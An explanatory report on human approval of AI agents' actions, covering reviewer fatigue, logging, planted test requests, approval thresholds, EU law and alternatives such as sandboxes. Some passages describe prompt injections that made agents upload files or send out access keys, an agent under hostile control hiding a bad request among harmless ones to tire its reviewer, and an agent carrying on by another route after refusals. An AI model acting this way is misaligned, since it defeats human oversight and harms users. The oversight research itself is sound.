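If the prompt displayed a command that runs a script, the log should also include a copy of the script as it was at the time, or nobody can later tell what the person approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends checking an agent's summaries of its work against the raw record of its actions, because the two can differ. It also suggests tracking whether the agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as the user tires. If they do, either the change in the messages or the load of requests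 could explain a worse decision.

A log should also link requests that serve the same purpose, because an approval may follow a refusal, as with the withdrawn drug orders in Seoul. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a shorter list of measures for routine monitoring: approvals per hour, time spent on each approval, how often people override the agent, and how many planted errors they detect.

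### What decision time can show

*How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert's analysis of 190 studies, found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most reading between 175 and 300. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word request takes 15 seconds to read. Someone who approves it after one second did not read it in full, because that would require reading 3,600 words a minute, far faster than anyone can read with good understanding.

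A fast approval may still be right, since a developer who has seen an agent run the same test thirty times can recognise the command at a glance. Fast approvals are more worrying when the text is new to the person, so the log should record whether they have seen it before. Another useful check is whether decision time rises with the length of the request. A reviewer who spends two seconds on both 20-word and 200-word requests is probably not reading the long ones.

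Long decision times are harder to interpret than short ones, because the person may have been reading the request or doing something else. The share of requests that someone answers too quickly to have read them is therefore more informative than the average decision time.

Records can show that reviewers spent very little time on each decision, as at the American health insurer Cigna. ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained documents showing that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had already flagged the claims, and one former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 refusals took ten seconds. Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The dispute is still in court. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports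 that patients asked in October 2026 to sue on behalf of 3 million people.

Nobody can study a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. But the review times don't show how many denials were wrong, since the software might have flagged the right claims. Denial was the easy answer here, as it was in the parole hearings.

Decision times become less useful as a measure once employers reward or punish reviewers for them. A former Cigna doctor interviewed for *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) had been catching wrong names and wrong body parts in patients' files, and said her managers told her to work faster. If employers instead set a minimum time per request, reviewers could easily meet it by leaving the window open.

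### Busy periods bring different requests

If people deny more requests in busy hours, they may have become more cautious, or the requests may have been riskier. For example, an agent may send most of its requests while it repairs a failed software release, and these may be riskier than the edits it proposes at other times.

A change in the cases can easily look like a change in the people reviewing them. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let a randomly chosen group of airport baggage screeners work for up to an hour at a time instead of the usual 20 minutes. Over the four months of the study, this group sent a growing share of bags for a search by hand. The share also grew in the group that kept the short sessions, and the researchers concluded that passengers' baggage had probably changed with the season. Without the second group,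 the increase could have been mistaken for a sign that long sessions gradually made screeners more cautious.

### Outcomes that nobody learns

When a developer denies a request, the action doesn't run, so nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. Appeals can expose some wrong denials, but only if somebody makes the effort. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal. One who did waited until seven months after his $350 blood test for an independent doctor to rule that it had been necessary. Agents usually have no appeals process, and a developer who wrongly denies a harmless command may find another way to do the job.

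Harm from approvals can surface late, so last week's approvals will look safer than last year's. An analyst can correct for the delay by counting only harm found within, say, 90 days of each approval and excluding approvals less than 90 days old. This count still omits harm that nobody discovers.

### Moving the threshold changes the mix

Raising the approval threshold can make reviewers appear more careful when they are not. For example, if 20 of 1,000 requests are bad, a reviewer who catches 60% of bad requests and wrongly denies 2% of acceptable ones will deny 12 bad requests and about 20 acceptable ones, for an approval rate of 96.8%.

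The company then stops requesting approval for 800 harmless actions. Of the 200 requests left, the same reviewer denies the same 12 bad ones and about 4 of the 180 acceptable ones. The denial rate has risen from 3.2% to 7.8%, and the share of denials that are correct has risen from 38% to 77%, even though the reviewer's judgement hasn't changed. Hospitals that switched off minor alerts faced the same problem when they counted how many alerts doctors accepted.

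The company can avoid this problem by comparing only the kinds of request that people see under both thresholds. In this example, the reviewer approved 92.2% of the 200 riskier requests both before and after the change. For this comparison, the company has to estimate risk the same way throughout. It should also log the actions that now run without a request, since some may be harmful.

### Getting closer to cause

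When several people share a queue, as pharmacists do, software can assign requests to them at random so that each gets a similar mix, much as the nurses on the Swedish helpline did. To measure the effect of approval frequency, the software must also randomly vary how many requests each reviewer gets, for instance by choosing each morning who will receive twice as many as a colleague. Sharing requests this way would seldom work for developers who supervise their own agents, because a colleague would not know what the agent was supposed to be doing.

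A company that plans to raise its threshold for requesting approval can switch one team at a time in a random order, as Dutch intensive care units did when they introduced new drug alerts. It can then compare the teams that have switched with those still waiting, to separate the effect of the new threshold from other changes, such as a new model that makes fewer mistakes. Like a fixed-number experiment, this design measures the combined effect of fewer requests and a larger share of bad ones.

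Comparing each reviewer's busy hours with their own quiet hours controls for lasting differences between reviewers, which can be large. In the airport study, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in threat detection as workload, time in the session, time of day and date combined.

Even within one person's records, though, carelessness can cause high load. An agent resumes work as soon as the developer approves, so a developer who approves without reading gets the next request sooner. Careless decisions then coincide with high load in the log, even if the load didn't cause them. The airport study has a similar problem. It measured load by how many images a screener had inspected per minute, so screeners who hurried would have raised their own figure.

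Events outside the reviewer's control avoid this problem. If a colleague falls ill and the others take over the queue, their load rises for a reason unrelated to how they work. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment. It is convincing only if nothing else changed. If the absent colleague normally handled the hardest requests, the others would receive harder requests as well as more of them.

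All of these designs still require knowing which decisions were correct. One way to find out is to have experts judge a random sample of past requests again without seeing the original decision, the reviewer's name or what happened afterwards. They should decide separately whether the action was bad and whether the prompt contained enough evidence to tell.

A simple random sample would waste most of the experts' time. In the example with 1,000 requests, the reviewer approved 968, of which 8 were bad, so a sample of 100 approvals would contain fewer than one bad request on average. If the experts instead drew 100 from the approvals among the 200 riskier requests, they would find about four bad requests. The analyst can sample risky requests more heavily, as long as each one gets less weight in the results.

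### A regression for approval logs

Once experts have labelled a sample of requests, a regression can estimate how decisions change with load while holding other recorded differences constant:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = *aᵢ* + *bL* + *rR* + *h* + *B* × (*s* + *gL*)

The terms are:

- *p*, the probability that reviewer *i* denies the request. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of denial.
- *aᵢ*, the reviewer effect, which is how readily that person denies requests in general.
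- *L*, the number of requests that arrived for the reviewer in the past hour, in tens.
- *R*, the risk estimated before the decision, and *r*, how strongly it affects denials.
- *h*, an adjustment for the time of day and the week.
- *B*, which is 1 if the experts judged the request bad and 0 if they judged it acceptable.
- *s*, how much more readily reviewers deny bad requests than acceptable ones when *L* is zero.
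- *b*, the effect of ten more requests an hour on denials of acceptable requests, and *g*, the additional effect on denials of bad ones.

If *b* is negative and *g* is zero, a higher load makes people more reluctant to deny both bad and acceptable requests, so their criterion has risen. If *g* is negative, a higher load makes them worse at telling bad requests from acceptable ones, so their sensitivity has fallen. For example, if *b* and *g* add up to −0.2, ten more requests an hour lower a reviewer's catch rate from 60% (odds of 1.5) to 55% (odds of about 1.23).

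The model should not adjust for decision time, because a heavy load can cause mistakes by making people hurry, and holding decision time constant would hide that part of the effect. The model also cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded. If bad requests in busy periods are harder to spot than their risk scores suggest, *g* will be negative even if people judge as well as they do in quiet periods.

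### Planted test requests

A company can plant test requests for which it already knows the right answer. If software picks both the test and its timing at random, the tests in busy hours will on average be no harder than those in quiet hours.

Airports have long used this method. Their software adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the scans of some passengers' bags, usually 1–4%. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener must inspect the bag again without the added image. Many countries require such tests, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

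Buser and colleagues used these images to measure whether load affects detection, in a regression with screener effects and adjustments for date and time of day. Among the 22 screeners who worked long sessions, the catch rate fell during a session when the load was high. For a typical screener at midday, with the load one standard deviation above average, it fell from an estimated 87% or so early in the session to about 81% late in it. At low and average loads, it stayed about the same. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found a similar pattern. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

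These measurements of people at work suggest that a heavy load does most harm when it lasts a long time. But only the length of the sessions was random, not the load. Screeners could also stop when they felt tired, so the late figures may leave out their worst performance. Baggage screening is a visual task with a 20-second limit, so applying the result to approvals is an inference.

Planted tests can show who detects more threats and whether detection is changing, but they may overstate how many real threats people catch. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared screeners' results on planted images with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the same airport. Screeners who detected more planted images were also more likely to find the real items. But they found only 79% of the real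 items, a lower rate than for planted images.

The number of tests also matters. Each screener needed about 100 tests before the scores were reliable enough to compare groups, and an average of 214 before they met the usual standard for decisions about individuals. A developer who answers 240 requests a day, 2% of them tests, would reach 100 tests in about a month of work, while someone who answers ten a day would need two years. Tests are therefore least informative about individuals who are seldom asked for approval, and a company would have to combine results from many of them.

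The airport's records also lacked a false-denial rate, because screeners rejected many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid. A company could estimate its approvers' false-denial rate by having experts re-examine a sample of the requests they denied.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes using planted tests and approval logs to help decide how a bank classifies an agent. An agent that is supposed to get a person's approval for every important action, such as one that fills in loan applications, would keep that classification only if the evidence shows real review. If reviewers consistently approve by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous, regardless of its settings. The planted tests would be incorrect but harmless proposals, which help distinguish reflexive approval from attentive supervision of a very good agent.

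### What planted tests cost

Testing adds work. Twenty tests among 1,000 requests, at 15 seconds each, take only five minutes, but each may interrupt the agent or the developer's work. The software must block every test, because a test that isn't blocked becomes a real incident.

Tests also change the behavior they measure. If 20 of 1,000 requests are bad, adding 20 bad test requests raises the share of bad requests from 2% to 3.9%. Research on rare targets suggests that people would then deny requests more readily, and airports plant test images partly for this reason. But the catch rate during a month of testing may not last once the tests stop. A company comparing busy and quiet periods should make tests the same percentage of requests in both.

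Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback has its own risk, because screeners who are told that they have not found a planted image may assume the bag is safe. A developer who stops a suspicious command and learns that it was not a test might likewise let it run, even though a real command could do real harm.

Finally, reviewers may learn to recognise tests. Screeners at one airport considered about a third of the planted images unrealistic. At the airport with the covert tests, catch rates on planted images rose over four years, while staff replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. As more screeners scored close to the maximum, the number of tests needed to tell them apart at the lower standard of reliability also rose from 93 to 189.

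A company could make plausible tests for an AI agent's reviewers by slightly altering genuine requests, for example by changing which folder a command deletes or who receives a file. Before using the tests, it could mix them with the agent's real mistakes and ask people who won't be tested to guess which are which. If these people can tell, the reviewers probably can too.

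## At what level of risk should a person be asked?

Most teams set their approval threshold by rule of thumb. A typical example is *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, advice from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to companies that run agents. It suggests letting agents read data without asking, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It also warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, and recommends adjusting the thresholds if the records show signs that reviewers are tired. AWS offers no data to support the warning and no method for setting the thresholds.

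A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on.

### A reviewer who never tires

Suppose an agent proposes an action that has probability *p* of causing harm of size *L*. A review imposes a burden *k*, which includes the reviewer's time, the interruption and the delay. The reviewer catches a fraction *h* of harmful actions.

If the action runs without a request, the expected loss is *pL*. If the agent asks, the company pays *k* and still suffers the harm whenever the action is bad and the reviewer misses it, so the expected loss is *k* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L*. Asking is cheaper when

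*k* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* > *k* / (*Lh*)

If a review takes 15 seconds, a bad action takes eight hours to repair and reviewers catch 80% of bad actions, asking saves time on average when the chance of harm is above 0.065%, or about one in 1,500. If each interruption takes three minutes in total, that threshold rises to about 0.8%. For an action that could destroy 1,000 hours of work, a 15-second review is worthwhile even if the chance of harm is only one in 190,000. On this reasoning, agents should ask before almost any action that could do serious damage.

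The formula leaves out false denials, which would raise the threshold. If the reviewer wrongly denies a share *f* of acceptable requests and each false denial causes a loss of *D*, the threshold becomes (*k* + *fD*) / (*hL* + *fD*). With 2% false denials that waste five minutes each, the threshold rises from 0.065% to 0.09%. The calculations below ignore false denials so that the effect of the number of requests is easier to see.

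### When each request weakens the others

Now suppose the catch rate, *h*(*n*), depends on the number of requests, *n*, that the person receives in a day. The team ranks the day's actions from most to least risky and asks about the first *n*. The probabilities of harm for those *n* actions add up to *P*(*n*), the expected number of bad requests the person reviews.

One more request, for an action with probability of harm *p*, has three effects. It costs *k* to review. It prevents an expected loss of *L* × *h*(*n*) × *p*. And it lowers the catch rate for all the other requests by |*h*′(*n*)|, where *h*′(*n*) is the change in the catch rate per additional request and the bars remove its minus sign. That lets through additional harm worth *L* × *P*(*n*) × |*h*′(*n*)|. The request is worth making when

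*p* > [*k* + *L*·*P*(*n*)·|*h*′(*n*)|] / [*L*·*h*(*n*)]

If the catch rate doesn't fall as requests are added, *h*′(*n*) is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If it does fall, the threshold is higher for two reasons. First, the added term in the numerator is the harm done through the other requests, which grows with the number of bad requests already under review. Second, the catch rate in the denominator is lower, since a tired reviewer is less likely to stop the new action if it is bad.

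When *k* is small enough to ignore, *L* cancels out:

*p* > *P*(*n*) × |*h*′(*n*)| / *h*(*n*)

The threshold is then the expected number of bad requests multiplied by the fraction of the catch rate lost with one more request. For example, if a person sees two bad requests a day and each additional request lowers their catch rate by 1% of its value, they should be asked only about actions with more than a 2% chance of harm.

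The severity of harm cancels out only because all bad actions here cause the same loss. If losses differ, the team should rank actions by expected loss, *p* × *L*, and replace *L*·*P*(*n*) with the total expected loss of the actions under review. An action with a 1% chance of losing 1,000 hours of work then takes priority for a request over one with a 50% chance of losing ten.

In the formula, the fall in the catch rate must also include every effect of the added requests. Low-risk requests take up time and lower the share of bad requests, which makes people less ready to deny a request. A fixed-number experiment would measure both effects together.

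### A worked example

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions a day. Ten carry a 20% risk of harm and 90 carry a 0.5% risk, so on average 2.45 would do harm if nobody reviewed them. The example ignores the burden of reviewing (*k* = 0). The reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions when there are up to 20 requests a day, and this rate falls by one percentage point with each further request, to a minimum of 20%.

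The table shows the expected number of harmful actions that get through when the agent asks about the riskiest actions first.

| Actions asked about | Catch rate | Harmful actions approved | Harmful actions never asked about | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 90% | 0.205 | 0.40 | 0.605 |
| 30 | 80% | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 20% | 1.96 | 0 | 1.96 |

The best number of requests is 20. A 21st would prevent about 0.0045 harmful actions, but it would also lower the catch rate from 90% to 89%, which would let through about 0.02 more of the harmful actions already under review. The formula gives a risk threshold of 2.3% at this point, and the remaining actions each carry a risk of only 0.5%.

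If the catch rate stayed at 90% however many requests arrived, the best policy would be to ask about all 100 actions, and only 0.245 harmful ones would get through. So the same agent and actions require opposite policies, depending on whether the reviewer's catch rate falls as requests increase.

The example assumes that a busy day weakens attention to every request, including the early ones. If each request weakened attention only to later ones, and risky actions came up at random times, asking about everything would let through about 1.03 harmful actions instead of 1.96. The best number of requests would then be about 26.

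A company could also be misled by changing its threshold in small steps. The catch rate reaches its floor of 20% at 90 requests a day, so further requests can't lower it. Asking about 90 actions lets 1.97 harmful ones through, and asking about 100 lets 1.96 through. A company that saw this slight improvement might conclude that it should ask more often, although cutting back to 20 requests would prevent more than two-thirds of the harm.

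### How steep must the decline be?

The fall of one point per request is an invented figure. The next table varies only that number in the example.

| Fall in catch rate per request beyond 20 | Best number of requests | Harmful actions let through at the best number | Harmful actions let through when asking about all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 0.1 points | 100 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
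| 0.2 points | 40 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 points | 20 | 0.605 | 1.23 |
| 1 point | 20 | 0.605 | 1.96 |

The best policy changes from asking about every action to asking about a fifth of them as the decline in approval quality rises from roughly 0.16 to 0.22 points per request. No study of approvals has measured this decline precisely enough to tell which side of that range a particular team is on.

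A team in this position can still compare the worst case for each policy. Asking about 20 actions lets 0.605 harmful ones through in every row of the table, at most 0.36 more than the best policy. Asking about all 100 can let through up to 1.36 more than the best policy. If the team trusts its risk estimates, asking about only 20 is safer here.

Two earlier results suggest roughly what thresholds are realistic. In the app-store experiment, the modeled catch rate fell from 89% to 54% over 71 warnings, an average relative drop of about 0.7% per warning. In Anthropic's coding test, the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a relative drop of at most about 2.4% per prompt. For a reviewer with two bad requests to catch, these drops would imply risk thresholds of roughly 1.4% and 5%.

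These figures are illustrations, not recommendations. Neither result shows that the number of requests caused the whole decline. If it caused only part of the decline, the thresholds should be lower.

### Knowing which actions are risky

The advice to ask less often depends on knowing which actions to ask about. Suppose the team in the example cannot tell the ten risky actions from the others and picks at random. Each request then has an average risk of 2.45%, and beyond 20 requests the expected number of harmful actions caught is

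0.0245 × *n* × (1.1 − 0.01*n*)

If the team chooses at random which actions to ask about, the fewest harmful actions get through when it asks about 55 of the 100. Reviewers then catch 55% of the harmful actions they are shown, and about 1.71 harmful actions get through in total, nearly three times as many as when the team can rank the risks. Asking about 20 random actions would let 2.01 through, slightly more than asking about all 100. A team that cuts its requests without a good way of choosing them can therefore make things worse, even if its reviewers are overloaded.

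Risk estimates can also be wrong in a way that changing the number of requests won't fix. If the 90 actions in the example carried a 5% risk instead of 0.5%, asking about 20 would let 4.25 harmful actions through a day. Asking about 40, which would now be the best number, would still let 4.05 through, most of which nobody would have seen. To find such an error, the team could have experts examine a random sample of actions that ran without a request. In a sample of 200, they would expect to find one harmful action if the estimate was right and ten if the true risk was 5%.

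*Oversight Has a Capacity* shows how hard it can be to rank actions by risk. Its program scored 125 mostly difficult actions, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. To request approval for every dangerous action, the program also had to request it for nearly all the safe ones. A stronger model did only slightly better. Ordinary actions are probably easier to rank, but the most important mistakes may well come from the difficult ones.

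AWS recommends fixed rules for deciding which actions need approval, because text that misleads an agent could also mislead a language model that scores the agent's requests. Rules are predictable, but they can't catch every harmful use of a permitted command, and automatic approvers designed to catch them also make mistakes.

### Simulations of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* also simulates a person reviewing the actions that its program flags. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, after which the catch rate declines to 20%. The paper varies that number, which it calls the reviewer's capacity, and looks for the share of actions to ask about that lets the fewest dangerous ones through.

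| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at the best share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, asking about everything was worse than asking about roughly two-thirds of the actions. But the paper assumed that its simulated reviewer gets worse with every request, and did not measure this decline in people. That assumption makes it unsurprising that asking less often can help.

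The best shares are also a poor guide to how often an ordinary agent should ask. The paper labels 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as needing approval or blocking, so a policy that asks about two-thirds of them asks about roughly as many actions as it labels that way. If only one in a hundred of an agent's proposed actions is bad, the best share could be far lower.

Even the best policies overloaded the reviewer. Asking about 64% of 125 actions means 80 requests, well above a capacity of 10 or 25. This was still better than asking about fewer, because an exhausted reviewer in the simulation catches one in five dangerous actions, while a dangerous action that runs without a request is never caught. The result depends partly on that assumed catch rate, and overloading reviewers would be harder to justify if tired reviewers approved everything.

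The same assumptions suggest that a higher threshold would help against an agent under hostile control that hides a bad request among harmless ones. When a simulated reviewer with a capacity of 25 had to review 88% of routine actions, it approved the bad request 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it had to review only 26%, it caught the bad request every time until there had been about 100 harmless actions. The higher threshold only delays the problem, because both policies failed equally often once there were enough harmless actions.

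A fixed threshold does not account for how tired the reviewer is. Researchers on "learning to defer", who train programs to decide which cases to handle themselves and which to hand to a person, have begun to account for this. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present a method called FALCON that considers both the current case and how many cases the person has already handled. It might give a difficult case to a fresh expert but not give an equally difficult one to a tired expert.

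In tests of FALCON, the simulated expert's performance improves briefly during a warm-up, then declines slowly, then faster, and finally levels off. FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to hand over, within upper and lower limits on the expert's share of the work. The lower limit stops FALCON from handing over no cases, and the upper limit stops it from handing over all of them.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that assume an expert's accuracy never changes. They used four sets of images, including photographs of everyday objects and slides of colon tissue, and averaged accuracy over every possible division of work between program and expert. FALCON's average accuracy was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than that of the best other method on each set.

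FALCON's advantage depended on how quickly the expert tired. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on one fatigue pattern at a time, using the photographs, FALCON led by 5.0 points with an expert who tired rapidly, 3.8 with one who tired at a normal rate, and 0.8 with one who remained accurate. A company whose reviewers' accuracy barely declines over a day would therefore gain little from such a system.

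These tests used a simulated expert instead of people. The closest they came to human data was a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON also performed best when the simulated expert followed that curve. But the simulation rests on the assumptions that every case is equally tiring, the expert recovers only overnight, and errors are random. In the approval experiments described earlier, people missed some kinds of bad request much more often than others.

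Another difference is that in FALCON's tests, a trained program classifies the cases that the person doesn't get, while an agent's action may simply run if the person isn't asked. In that case, raising the threshold in the afternoon would let riskier actions through unchecked just because it is late, unless an automatic approver reviews them or they wait until the next morning.

*Approve What, Exactly?* simulated several approval policies and found that their ranking changed with the assumed rate of fatigue. Until researchers measure that rate in people, simulations can show which assumptions favour asking less often, but not how often a real team should ask.

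### Attention that several systems share

The idea that one request can leave less attention for others is an old one in computer security. In *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, Böhme and Grossklags (2011) argued that human attention is scarce and that every false alarm or needless question uses up some that other systems need. Economists call this a negative externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Böhme and Grossklags argued that makers of security software have an incentive to use too much of people's attention, and they discussed several remedies, including a tax on using it.

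In the threshold formula, the term *L*·*P*(*n*)·|*h*′(*n*)| is that externality, and a tax of this size would make whoever sends a request take its full effect into account. In the worked example, adding the 21st request results in an additional 0.02 harmful actions being approved. If each takes eight hours to repair, the request adds about ten minutes of expected repair time, which teams would miss if they counted only the perhaps 15 seconds it takes to read.

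The problem is worse when several agents send requests to the same person. Suppose a developer uses two agents, each with the 100 actions of the worked example. Each agent's maker has set it to send 20 requests a day, the best number for a reviewer with no other requests. The developer receives 40 requests, so the catch rate falls to 70% and about 2.03 harmful actions get through. If each agent asked only about its ten riskiest actions, the catch rate would stay at 90% and 1.30 harmful actions would get through.

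A threshold therefore has to account for everything the person is asked to approve, just as the US limit on cervical slides counts those that a screener examines at other laboratories. An agent's maker usually can't see the other requests, but an employer can. The employer could put all its agents' requests in one queue and rank them together, so that an agent with few dangerous actions doesn't use up attention needed for another agent's requests.

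Böhme and Grossklags's account is a model. It fits the experiments in which people who had clicked through harmless notifications paid less attention to a security warning, but it does not give the amount of harm an extra request does by reducing attention to other requests. Estimating that harm again requires knowing how much each request lowers the catch rate.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain regulated products. A developer's coding agent would not normally count as high-risk. Companies that develop high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026).

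The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

The article neither requires a person to approve every action nor limits how many requests one person may receive. Asking only about riskier actions seems compatible with oversight that is commensurate with the risks. But a company that sent people more requests than they could judge might find it hard to argue that those people were effectively overseeing the system. Both points are interpretations of the wording, which a court or regulator could read differently.

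The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, migration, border control and asylum work. The rule doesn't limit how many checks each person does, so if an employer meets it without hiring more staff, each person's number of checks doubles.

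Knowing about automation bias also does little to protect reviewers from a heavy load. Urging people to pay attention did not stop the decline in the early experiments on long watches, and awareness of the bias gives a reviewer no extra time. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the number of requests each reviewer gets depends on the threshold that a provider builds in, but also on how many agents an employer runs and how many people it assigns to review them.

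These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028.

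Companies preparing for those dates should check whether official guidance, such as AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), addresses the number of requests per person. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, wrote theguideline as a non-binding guide to Article 14 and plans to update it to reflect the Omnibus. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 instead cover which systems count as high-risk, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

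Technical standards may eventually provide more detail. A company that follows the official European standards can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements, but most of these standards were still in preparation in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). AESIA's guide lists one on logging, transparency and human oversight among those under development. If that standard required companies to record how many requests each person receives and how many planted errors that person catches, the records would provide the measurements needed to set a threshold.

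## What can replace a request for approval, and what does it cost?

When a team raises its approval threshold, more actions run without a person's decision. In the worked example above, asking about only the 20 riskiest of 100 daily actions let through 0.605 harmful actions a day, including 0.40 that the agent never asked about. If another safeguard stopped 80% of those unasked harmful actions, the total would fall to about 0.29. The benefit of asking less therefore depends on how well other safeguards stop harmful actions that no longer need approval.

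### Restricted environments

One substitute is to limit the damage an action can do, so that it matters less whether anyone approved it. A sandbox does this by restricting which files and internet addresses a program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code. Commands inside it can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved addresses. The operating system enforces both limits, so they also apply to any script that a command starts. Claude Code asks the user only when a command needs to go beyond these limits.

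The sandbox needs to restrict both network and file access. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any access key it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and then use the network.

Anthropic found that the sandbox cut approval requests by 84% in its own use. A developer who used to answer 240 requests a day would then answer about 38. If two of the 240 were bad and both remained, the share of bad requests would rise from 0.8% to about 5%, which should make the developer more willing to deny them. But Anthropic did not publish how often people caught bad requests before and after the change, so the 84% measures only the drop in the number of requests.

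The developer no longer sees what the agent does inside the sandbox, where it can still ruin a day's work in the project folder or write a faulty program that somebody later runs elsewhere. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also works in a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.

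A boundary can also let through more than its designers expect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's online service, so the service's address was on the approved list. Hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on the service. Anthropic fixed the flaw and concluded that approving an address means approving everything a program can do there. Cowork's isolation also shut out the software that companies use to monitor their computers, so security teams could not watch the agent live.

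A sandbox can protect people in cases where approval probably would not. In an internal test, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send access keys to an outside address. Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Someone who has just entered an instruction will probably approve the action that carries it out, but a sandbox that keeps the keys out of the agent's reach prevents the loss even if they do.

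### Standing rules

With a standing rule, a user decides on a whole class of actions in advance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that 14 of 21 agent products let users write rules or policies, 15 ask for approval during the work, and 16 let users limit what the agent can access.

Once a rule allows something, the user is no longer shown any action that fits it, including ones they did not foresee when they wrote it. Many rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of Claude Code users have rules that allow every shell command, and 43% have rules that allow interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python. An agent can do almost anything through Python, so allowing it is hardly narrower than allowing every command. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules for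 shell commands, but either way at least 24% of users had a rule this broad. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python".

Permissions also tend to grow. Each click on "always allow" adds to what the agent may do, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found no product with a systematic way to narrow permissions again. Some products rely on the agent to obey plain-language rules, which may fail if the agent misreads them or an attacker misleads it.

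Cautious rules, by contrast, only postpone the decision, because they tell the agent to ask. Most rules in Yan's experiment were of this kind, and the group that wrote rules blocked less overreach than the group that decided on every action.

### Approving a whole plan

A developer can also approve a plan once and let the agent carry it out, so one decision replaces perhaps 60. The plan shows what the work is for, which a single command often doesn't. But the developer no longer sees the individual commands or notices when the agent departs from the plan.

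Even a faithful agent has to interpret what the developer approved. "Clean up old branches" could mean deleting them only from the developer's computer or also from the server shared with colleagues. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* argues that users cannot list every necessary permission beforehand, because new subtasks emerge as the agent works.

In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note then lead the agent to copy the full invoices into the report. The plan was reasonable when the user approved it, and "send the report" still describes what the agent does. Only a check just before sending could reveal that the report's contents have changed.

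The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans doesn't show how often the agent departs from a plan that the user approved.

### Predicting what a person would choose

A program might learn from someone's past decisions and make the next ones for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 Americans what data they would let an imaginary assistant share with various tools, such as passport details with a travel service. They built a program that predicted each person's answers from that person's earlier choices and those of similar people.

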